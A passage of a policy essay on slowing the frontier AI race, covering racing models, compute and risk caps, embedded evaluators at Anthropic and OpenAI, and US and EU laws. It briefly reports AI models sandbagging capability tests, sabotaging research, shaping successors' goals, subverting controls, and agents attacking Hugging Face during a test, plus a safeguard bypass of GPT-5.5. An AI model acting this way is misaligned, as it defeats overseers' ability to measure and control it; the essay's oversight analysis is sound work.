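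Han and colleagues then let careful developers slow down careless ones by giving up some of their own speed. This reduces carelessness in the middle range, where it does harm. But if punishment slows the punisher only a little and its target a lot, it also suppresses risk-taking below 33 per cent, where the group benefits from it. Rewarding careful developers with extra speed avoids this problem, though it is usually less effective in the middle range. The main results also hold if careless developers are sometimes found out and lose that round's earnings, because the final prize is so large that one round's earnings hardly matter. Similarly, a fine based on current sales might do little to deter a developer that expects to dominate the market later. A penalty that slows it down or takes away the prize should work better.

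In this model, developers punish one another. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds an outside institution that can slow careless developers. Punishing every careless developer still discourages useful risk-taking when the danger is low. A milder sanction discourages it less, but also works less well when the danger is moderate.

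Their alternative is to punish only developers that promised to be careful and then broke the promise. A developer that refuses to promise can't exploit the caution of most careful developers in the model, because they take precautions only when their rival has promised too. The arrangement increases safety in the middle range and doesn't punish developers that take risks openly when the danger is low.

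This solution is clever, but it may not address the most important problem for frontier AI. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the underlying race, treats a setback as a loss to the careless developer alone, although it acknowledges that other people could suffer too. If an AI disaster would harm the public, the range in which skipping precautions is beneficial is smaller than the table shows and may disappear. It would then be hard to defend letting developers avoid punishment by declining to promise anything. The warning about over-regulation is still useful, since a government may have to choose its penalties before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is.

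### Rules that backfire

A rule can also be too lenient. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low safety standard can leave a product less safe than no standard would, even if every company complies. In the paper's model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Both can make the product safer, but each company's costs rise steeply as it adds more safety. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

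In the simplest version, with an equal split and no rule, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.5 and each company makes a profit of about 0.19. If a law makes only the adapter responsible for delivering a safety level of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeded, the original developer can add no safety at all, knowing that the adapter must supply the full 0.4 or abandon the product. The adapter supplies it because it can still make a profit of 0.04, while the original developer's profit rises to 0.20. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect.

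A stricter rule on both companies does much better. If the original developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each company earns 0.25 and the product is twice as safe as it was with no rule. A promise between the companies couldn't have achieved this, because the adapter would have gained by stopping at 0.75 once the original developer had reached 0.5. Laufer and colleagues call this kind of regulation a commitment device. It does the same job as a penalty above 2 in the game between A and B.

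Their companies are partners, though, and customers reward them for safety, so the result doesn't show that a lenient rule would make rival frontier developers less careful. It is a better argument against regulating the businesses that use AI but not the developers of the underlying models.

Rival developers can undo part of a rule in another way. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The sooner a developer builds AI that is better than human scientists, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. Each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds but keeps the whole benefit of its speed. In the main scenario, a racing developer will accept another month's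 delay only if it reduces the danger 33 times as much as the three would require if they decided together.

The racing developers use 50 per cent of their computing power for capability research and 5 per cent for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a rule makes them use 25 per cent for safety, they raise capability research to 75 per cent and leave nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent. A limit on capability research could reduce it much further. The limit that would be best for the three developers together lowers it to 6 per cent, even with safety's share still at 5 per cent. That limit is almost a pause, because capability research falls to 0.06 per cent of computing power and the critical period of development takes 69 months instead of 18.

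These numbers aren't forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that developers would spend 50 per cent on capability research. If the starting danger is 25 per cent, the best common limit reduces it to about 4 per cent, so the absolute benefit is far smaller. The direction of the result is more credible than its size: a rule that requires more safety work without limiting speed leaves developers with most of their reasons to race.

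### One developer outside the rule

A common limit works only if it covers enough developers. Gan also calculates what happens if only one of the three developers is limited to 0.06 per cent. The other two slow down a little, from 50 to 35 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction from limiting all three.

A law is more likely to cover the largest developers and exempt a smaller one, partly to avoid the regulatory capture that critics fear. Suppose the law covers A and B, but C is below its threshold. The expected penalty of 2.5 would be enough to restrain A and B if C also held back. But C faces no penalty, so it races.

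Let x be the number of points that C's racing takes from a developer that restrains itself, for example by winning its customers. For simplicity, assume that a developer can avoid this loss entirely by racing. Then racing gains A an extra x points whatever B does. The penalty has to exceed 2 + x to keep A restrained when B restrains, and 1 + x to keep A restrained when B races. At a penalty of 2.5, the result depends on how strong C is:

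| Loss to a restrained developer from C's racing (x) | What A and B do |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | Both restrain |
| Between 0.5 and 1.5 | One restrains and one races |
| More than 1.5 | Both race |

If C is years behind, x is close to zero and the exemption does little harm. A and B can ignore C, and the law spares a small company a large expense. If C is about to catch up, the same exemption can lead A and B to race again, even though their own penalties have not changed. If racing would recover only half of what C takes, C would have to pose twice the threat to have this effect.

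The government could respond with a harsher penalty. If x is 2, an expected penalty above 4 points would keep A and B restrained. If the government catches one breach in four, the fine would have to be more than 16 points. But A and B would then get only 1 point each, the same as in the original race without a law, while C continued to advance. If x were greater than 2, obeying the law would leave A and B worse off than they were in the unregulated race.

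Extending the rule to C is usually better. A threshold based on a model's capabilities could do this automatically, since C would come under the law before it caught up. A threshold based on revenue or training cost might not, because C could approach the frontier cheaply by copying what A and B had worked out. Companies would also have a reason to stay just below any threshold, so officials would need to revise it as the technology changed. These remedies work only if the government can regulate C. It may not be able to if C is foreign, which is one reason to take seriously the warning in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that domestic pacing rules can increase global risk.

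## What would the government have to measure and punish?

A penalty deters only breaches that the government can detect, so an order to "slow down" is too vague to enforce. Officials need something they can measure, a limit on it, and people with enough access to check that developers comply.

The government could test the finished model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants qualified outsiders to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed. But like any test before release, this would delay products rather than development.

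To limit the speed of development itself, inspectors have to measure what happens inside the company. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four ways to do this. The group, whose scenario supplied the 75 per cent risk in Gan's model, worked out the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative. They are still specific enough to show what an inspector would have to look for.

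### Limits on computing power

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause. Developers could use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers, and would have to leave the rest idle. Training a stronger model would be a breach. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order this today with almost no preparation. It would also be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector who found a frontier training run wouldn't need to establish its size or purpose.

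However, staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply, and a company could stockpile training data for use after the pause. Companies might therefore recover some of the lost progress quickly. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under other limits.

For that stage, it proposes dividing up each developer's computing power. At least 70 per cent would have to serve outside customers, and at least 25 per cent would go to safety research that the company publishes or to outside safety nonprofits. That leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable, a tenth of the share that Gan's racing developers use. Auditors with access throughout the company would compare its claims with what its machines were doing. The group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

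A company could disguise its research as serving customers. For example, a friendly outside firm could use the company's models to generate training data and sell it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and auditors would have to check for both.

Safety research is harder to police because much of it also makes models more capable, and the company can tell safety research from capability research better than any regulator can. The group would require companies to publish the research instead of asking auditors to classify each project. A company that used its safety share for capability research would then pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. But if researchers had to publish everything, the company might keep its real code and algorithms out of their experiments, which would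 make the work less useful. The group would therefore allow some exceptions to the publication rule, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. It would set the minimum safety share at about 5 per cent to start, and raise it to 25 per cent only if the arrangement was producing safety research without too much progress in capabilities.

Even then, its calculations assume that the published safety work contributes as much to capabilities as another 5 per cent of computing power would. The rule also limits a percentage rather than a total, so a developer that doubled its computing power could double its capability research without breaking it.

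Officials would therefore have to measure capabilities as well, and tighten the floors if models improved too quickly. They could use something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and include some private tests to make cheating harder. A developer might train its models to deliberately do badly on these tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the relevant tasks and checking whether its score jumped, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deception.

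### Older models for AI research

The government could also limit the use of AI to build better AI. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with AI research. A developer that finished training a model in January would have to wait until October to use it in AI research, several times longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed.

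The delay would slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. It would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor's goals. The public would probably have used the model for some time before the developer relied on it. If AI improves slowly, the rule would barely hold developers back, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development therefore have less reason to object.

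It should be easy to establish when a model finished training, although the rule would have to say whether further training changes that date. It would be harder to decide what counts as AI research. The rule would clearly forbid an engineer from asking a new model to write training code, but it is less clear whether it would forbid asking the model to fix a data-storage program that researchers happen to use. Auditors would need to see what staff ask the models to do and decide which requests count as research. Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be valuable, but a company could hide other work under them, and the AI Futures Project would drop them if they proved too easy to abuse.

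### A cap on risk

Computing power and the age of a model are substitutes for danger, which is what the government wants to limit. The AI Futures Project would ideally cap risk directly. Several independent assessors would work inside each company and estimate the chance that its operations in the coming months would lead to a catastrophe. The government would average their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and punish any company whose average exceeded the limit.

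A developer could then earn the right to move faster by becoming safer. It might choose an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but easier to control, or withdraw a model it had caught trying to influence its successor. A limit on computing power would not reward either decision.

The group's example of the cap covers 1.5 years, from when AI can do all of a company's coding to when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. In this example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 per cent if development continues at full speed. Under the cap, the United States could reduce the risk to about 40 per cent and still stay ahead of China. The group says that, with three frontier companies, this total allows each company an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month.

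The chance that all three companies get through a month safely is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.97. The chance that they get through n months is 0.97ⁿ, which falls to about 0.60 after 17 months. The total risk is then about 40 per cent, although each company alone has caused only a 16 per cent risk.

The result depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts:

| Monthly risk from each of three companies | Total after 12 months | Total after 18 months | Total after 30 months |
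|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17% | 24% | 36% |
| 1% | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 75% | 90% |

The full-speed risk of 75 per cent over 18 months equals about 2.5 per cent a month for each company. But a company that slows down to meet the cap will probably take longer to finish the same work. If the period grows from 18 months to 30, a monthly risk of 1 per cent produces a total of 60 per cent. To keep the total at 40 per cent, the monthly cap would have to be about 0.57 per cent. If a government set only a monthly limit, every company could therefore comply and the total risk could still rise well above the government's target.

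Nearly all the inputs are guesses. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to control, and it offers the 75 per cent, the 40 per cent and the 1.5 years only as examples. The number of companies could also change. The table assumes that the risk is the same every month, though the group expects later months to be more dangerous, and that the companies' risks are independent, though several companies could make the same mistake. The target is also very lenient compared with US aviation rules, which the group notes allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

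Nobody could tell from experience whether the assessors were right until it was too late. A company with a true risk of 1 per cent a month has an 84 per cent chance of going 17 months without a disaster, and a company with twice that risk has a 71 per cent chance. A clean record therefore barely helps to distinguish a company that obeys the cap from one that breaks it badly.

Assessors would have to rely mostly on tests and on their understanding of how the company works. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that this gets harder as systems become more complex. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives no numerical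 risk estimates in its existing assessment of several developers.

Assessors would also have to agree on what they were estimating. A takeover that had killed a billion people would be easy to recognize, but by then the government might have no power to respond. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive being unable to shut down the company's data centre, would be more useful but harder to define.

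### Inspectors inside the company

Enforcing most of these rules requires someone who can see the company's internal records, as Amodei's embedded evaluators would. These evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them.

Leicht makes a good case in *send them in* for keeping such people in place permanently. Many serious risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run, which a company may make long before it has a product to test. Even the company can miss the consequences. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training, and that the company discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who only read the company's incident reports would have missed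 it too.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic defends comparing AI evaluators to bank supervisors by arguing that a large bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its supervisors or send them home, whereas AI companies invited the evaluators now working in them.

Anthropic has gone furthest. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, the architecture of Anthropic's models. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval.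 Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights than it gives METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also at an early stage.

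OpenAI's program, which it announced in November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is considerably narrower. It has four outside assessors:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.
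- Transluce has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects are useful, but thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can send those results to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. This restriction leaves a large gap for a regulator interested in pacing, since the most advanced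 models may stay inside a company for months before public release.

Assessors also have limited access to staff and internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't already approved, and no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

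Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes his account. Whoever is right, inspectors learn less from employees who think it is risky to speak openly.

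The other signatories of the White House accord (Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, which is a much weaker promise than continuing access like an employee's.

### Are the evaluators too close to the companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when people who are supposed to oversee an industry come to serve its interests. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Some of the evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, who generally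 can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

Karpf is more worried about money. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who has the same skills as the company's staff and sits in the same office for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to join the company. Matching the salaries would take a rich funder, and the most likely funders have a stake in the developers.

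Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, but it has a valuable relationship to protect.

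The companies and evaluators have partial replies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer they assess. Clubic adds that METR's embedded team keeps its work separate even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI and will publish a record of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should make it harder to move straight from inspecting a company to working for it. A practical defence of evaluators with friends in the industry is that few people understand frontier models and many of them know one another.

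None of this shows that METR has softened a finding to please a developer. Friendships and shared offices justify suspicion and strict disclosure rules, but an evaluator's dependence on the company for access seems more serious. Without legal rights, an evaluator has to negotiate over what it can publish. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible.

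Even a fully independent team can be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack supports him. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and an outside researcher had only six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

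Government inspectors can have the same problems if the law gives them too little power or money. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final version. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a US framework that would require testing by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. The centre couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, for example because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model anyway.

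### Clear rules and difficult judgments

Even with enough inspectors and legal powers, the government has to choose between rules that are easy to check and rules that fit its purpose. The AI Futures Project finds that a fixed limit on computing power gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The time would be more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger AI systems can help with safety research. A cap on risk could apply most of the restraint in that later period, but only if the assessors judged the risk well and resisted pressure from companies to lower their estimates.

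Mistakes also weaken deterrence. The earlier calculations assumed that the government never punishes a developer that has obeyed the rule. If it sometimes does, an obedient developer can expect to pay something too, and only the difference gives it a reason to obey:

Deterrent = (chance of punishment after a breach − chance of punishment without one) × fine

In the original game between A and B, the fine multiplied by the difference between the share of breaches caught and the share of obedient developers wrongly accused has to exceed 2 points. Suppose auditors of a computing limit catch 80 per cent of breaches and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of obedient developers. The difference is 75 percentage points, so a fine of 2.7 points is enough. If risk assessors catch 60 per cent of breaches and wrongly accuse 30 per cent of obedient developers, the difference is only 30 percentage points and the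 fine has to be about 6.7 points. These rates are invented, but a rule that relies on disputed judgments will generally need a harsher punishment to have the same effect, which does more harm to developers who are wrongly accused.

Political abuse could reduce the difference in the same formula to zero. A company that officials fined whatever it did would have no reason to obey, and neither would a favourite that they never punished. The AI Futures Project thinks a cap on risk is especially vulnerable to such abuse because nobody can easily prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. A computing limit applies the same percentages to everyone. An official could still take a bribe to overlook a violation, but the company's computing records might expose the violation.

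Amodei tries to limit this danger by letting the government block models only for his four risks and by calling for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He would accept either a government agency or private evaluators that the government licenses and inspects. Licensed evaluators would give politicians less influence over individual decisions, but companies that could choose their own evaluator might pick a lenient one.

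The government could also use assessors' estimates of risk to help set the computing limits for all developers, and punish developers only for things an inspector can prove, such as a hidden training run, false records or a refusal to give access. Companies would still lobby the assessors, but a biased estimate would affect all of them and couldn't single out one for a fine. The drawback is that careless and careful developers would face the same limits, which gives up much of what made the cap on risk attractive.

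## Do the laws now in force restrain the race?

No American or European law now in force limits how capable an AI model may become or how fast a developer may improve it. Existing laws mostly require developers to publish their plans for handling severe risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois has added outside audits. The European Commission can order a developer to take a model off the European market, the strongest power in any of these laws.

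How much each law restrains the race depends on whom it binds, what it forbids, who checks compliance, and whether the penalty would exceed what a developer gains by breaking it.

### The state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly report to the state on risks from models they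 use internally.

SB 53 lets a developer choose most of what its framework promises, but then requires it to comply. If a developer promised to stop training at a certain level of danger and continued anyway, California could sue it. This resembles the proposal by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues to punish only developers that break a promise. But the developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's in February 2026, which dropped a pledge to pause, would therefore be legal. Companies that expect the state to enforce their promises also have a reason to promise less.

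SB 53 does not provide for inspectors. California's Office of Emergency Services relies on reports from developers and the public. Employees who handle safety risks can go to the Attorney General, who alone can sue for a penalty. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the attack its agents carried out on Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

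In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, which prepare for outside audits without requiring them. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and SB 813 sets out how outside organizations can assess AI systems, as CIO Dive reports. The state has until January 2028 to take the first steps towards choosing those organizations. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records an earlier version that would have given developers a reason to take part. If someone sued over an injury and an approved organization had already certified the model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care. The summary of the final law does not mention that incentive.

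New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have limited releases, though not training, by forbidding a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a replacement that follows California's approach much more closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, but the state has cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

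Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the first state law to require third-party audits of large frontier developers, MLex (2026) reports, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own safety plan unnoticed, but they don't make the plan more demanding.

The companies' support is less surprising given that stricter bills failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. States have so far mostly required what careful companies already did, which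 helps restrain careless companies but does little to slow the careful ones, including those in the lead.

### The EU and the White House accord

The EU AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Stricter duties apply to models that could pose "systemic" risks. The Act presumes such risks for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law, although the Act doesn't require evaluations by third parties.

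The Commission's AI Office checks that developers comply. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The duty to reduce risk is closer to a limit than anything in the state laws. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, commits them to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But each company sets its own criteria. The figure of 10²⁵ operations only determines which models get extra scrutiny, and a developer can exceed it as often and by as much as it likes.

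The White House accord of September 2026 has the weakest enforcement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure, but not a fine.

### Is the fine larger than the gain?

A developer can comply with all of these rules and still train the strongest model it can, as fast as it can. In the original game between A and B, the government needed an expected penalty above 2 points to stop them racing, but under these laws the penalty for racing is zero. Fines matter only when a developer is also tempted to break a rule in order to race, for instance by skipping a risk assessment to release a model sooner.

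The fines are also small. The table shows how long a company with $65 billion in yearly sales would need to bring in the amount of each one. Reuters, citing one source, reported sales of about that much for Anthropic in August 2026. For comparison, the table includes H.R. 9917, a bill in Congress that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down AI systems. The bill's proposed penalties come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

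| Rule | Maximum fine | Equivalent in sales |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of yearly turnover | $1.95 billion | 11 days |
| H.R. 9917 (not law), defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | 2.7 hours of each day |

California can fine a company for each violation, but it would need to prove 1,950 of them to match the EU's maximum.

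Even the EU's fine may be smaller than the gain from a breach. Suppose the company's sales grow by 10 per cent over three months because it released a model it should have held back. That adds $6.5 billion to its yearly sales, enough to cover the fine in less than four months. If sales grow by 30 per cent, the extra sales cover it in about five weeks. If the Commission detects and punishes only half of all breaches, the expected fine is just under $1 billion.

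The maximum fine could be smaller than this calculation suggests, because the Act bases it on turnover in the previous financial year. The $65 billion is an unaudited run rate, which projects a short period of recent sales over a full year, and a fast-growing company may have sold far less in the previous year. If it sold $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million. But extra sales aren't profit, so a company that spends most of its revenue on computing power would need longer to recover the fine than these figures suggest.

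Losing access to the European market would cost the company much more than the fine. If it makes a fifth of its sales in Europe and has to withdraw its models there, it loses as much as the maximum fine in about eight weeks, and the losses continue after that. This could deter a developer from releasing a dangerous model in Europe. It would do less to deter the developer from building one, because the developer could keep the model out of Europe, sell it elsewhere and use it to help build the next one.

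### Fifty states and one Congress

A US state can regulate developers based elsewhere because they want to do business in that state. New York's law covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, according to IRMI. Large developers are unlikely to give up their New York customers to avoid publishing a safety plan.

If an American state ordered a real slowdown, developers could move their training to another state, and the strict state would lose jobs and taxes without slowing the race much. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that technology companies in both the United States and China already use differences between jurisdictions to advance their own interests. American states therefore have a milder version of the problem that countries have, because Congress could bind every American developer at once.

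Congress could also preempt, or override, state AI laws without putting much in their place, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws.

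None of this is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Commission can erase a state's laws. Pressure can still work without a court ruling. Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026, before any court had decided the suits that xAI and the Justice Department brought, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That law covered more than frontier models, but a state that tried to slow frontier developers could expect similar suits.

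The main federal proposal has become friendlier to the states. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI for three years. In exchange, licensed auditors would have checked large developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

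Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would still have barred states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version that would make the federal rules a minimum and override only weaker state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), this version would also require developers to disclose their use of AI to build better AI and have auditors check it. Amodei worries most about this use of AI, but the outline wouldn't make companies limit it. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November.

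H.R. 9917 is the more direct attempt at restraint, since it would let officials order a developer to slow down. Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Officials could give the order only after an incident, and the bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing or involve systems a company hasn't offered to others. If the bill had been law, these exceptions might have kept the department from responding to the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test with an unreleased model and came to light two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

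As of 2 December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto them.

### Could the president order a slowdown now?

Several commenters on the AI Futures Project's proposals disputed its claim that the US government could already require companies to pace development, saying that no law allows this. One pointed out that no statute mentions frontier training runs or limits on capability, so the president would have to stretch a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

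The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most plausible candidate. It lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. The critic calls this a tool for making factories produce more, and thinks courts would reject its use to make data centres do less. This slightly oversimplifies the Act, since giving a scarce material to one user means denying it to another. During the Korean War, officials used the Act to restrict civilian use of metals such as copper and aluminium, but their aim was to supply weapons makers, not to limit civilian products they thought dangerous. To control a material throughout the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence.

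The Act's wording may fit some of the AI Futures Project's ideas better than others. An order to divide computing power among customers, safety research and capability research at least looks like an allocation. An order to leave the chips idle is much harder to describe that way. Congress also has to renew the Act's main powers periodically, so a slowdown based on them could lapse.

The same Act gives the government a stronger legal basis for demanding information. President Biden relied on the Act in 2023 when he ordered developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one. Such an order would help officials monitor the race but would not slow it.

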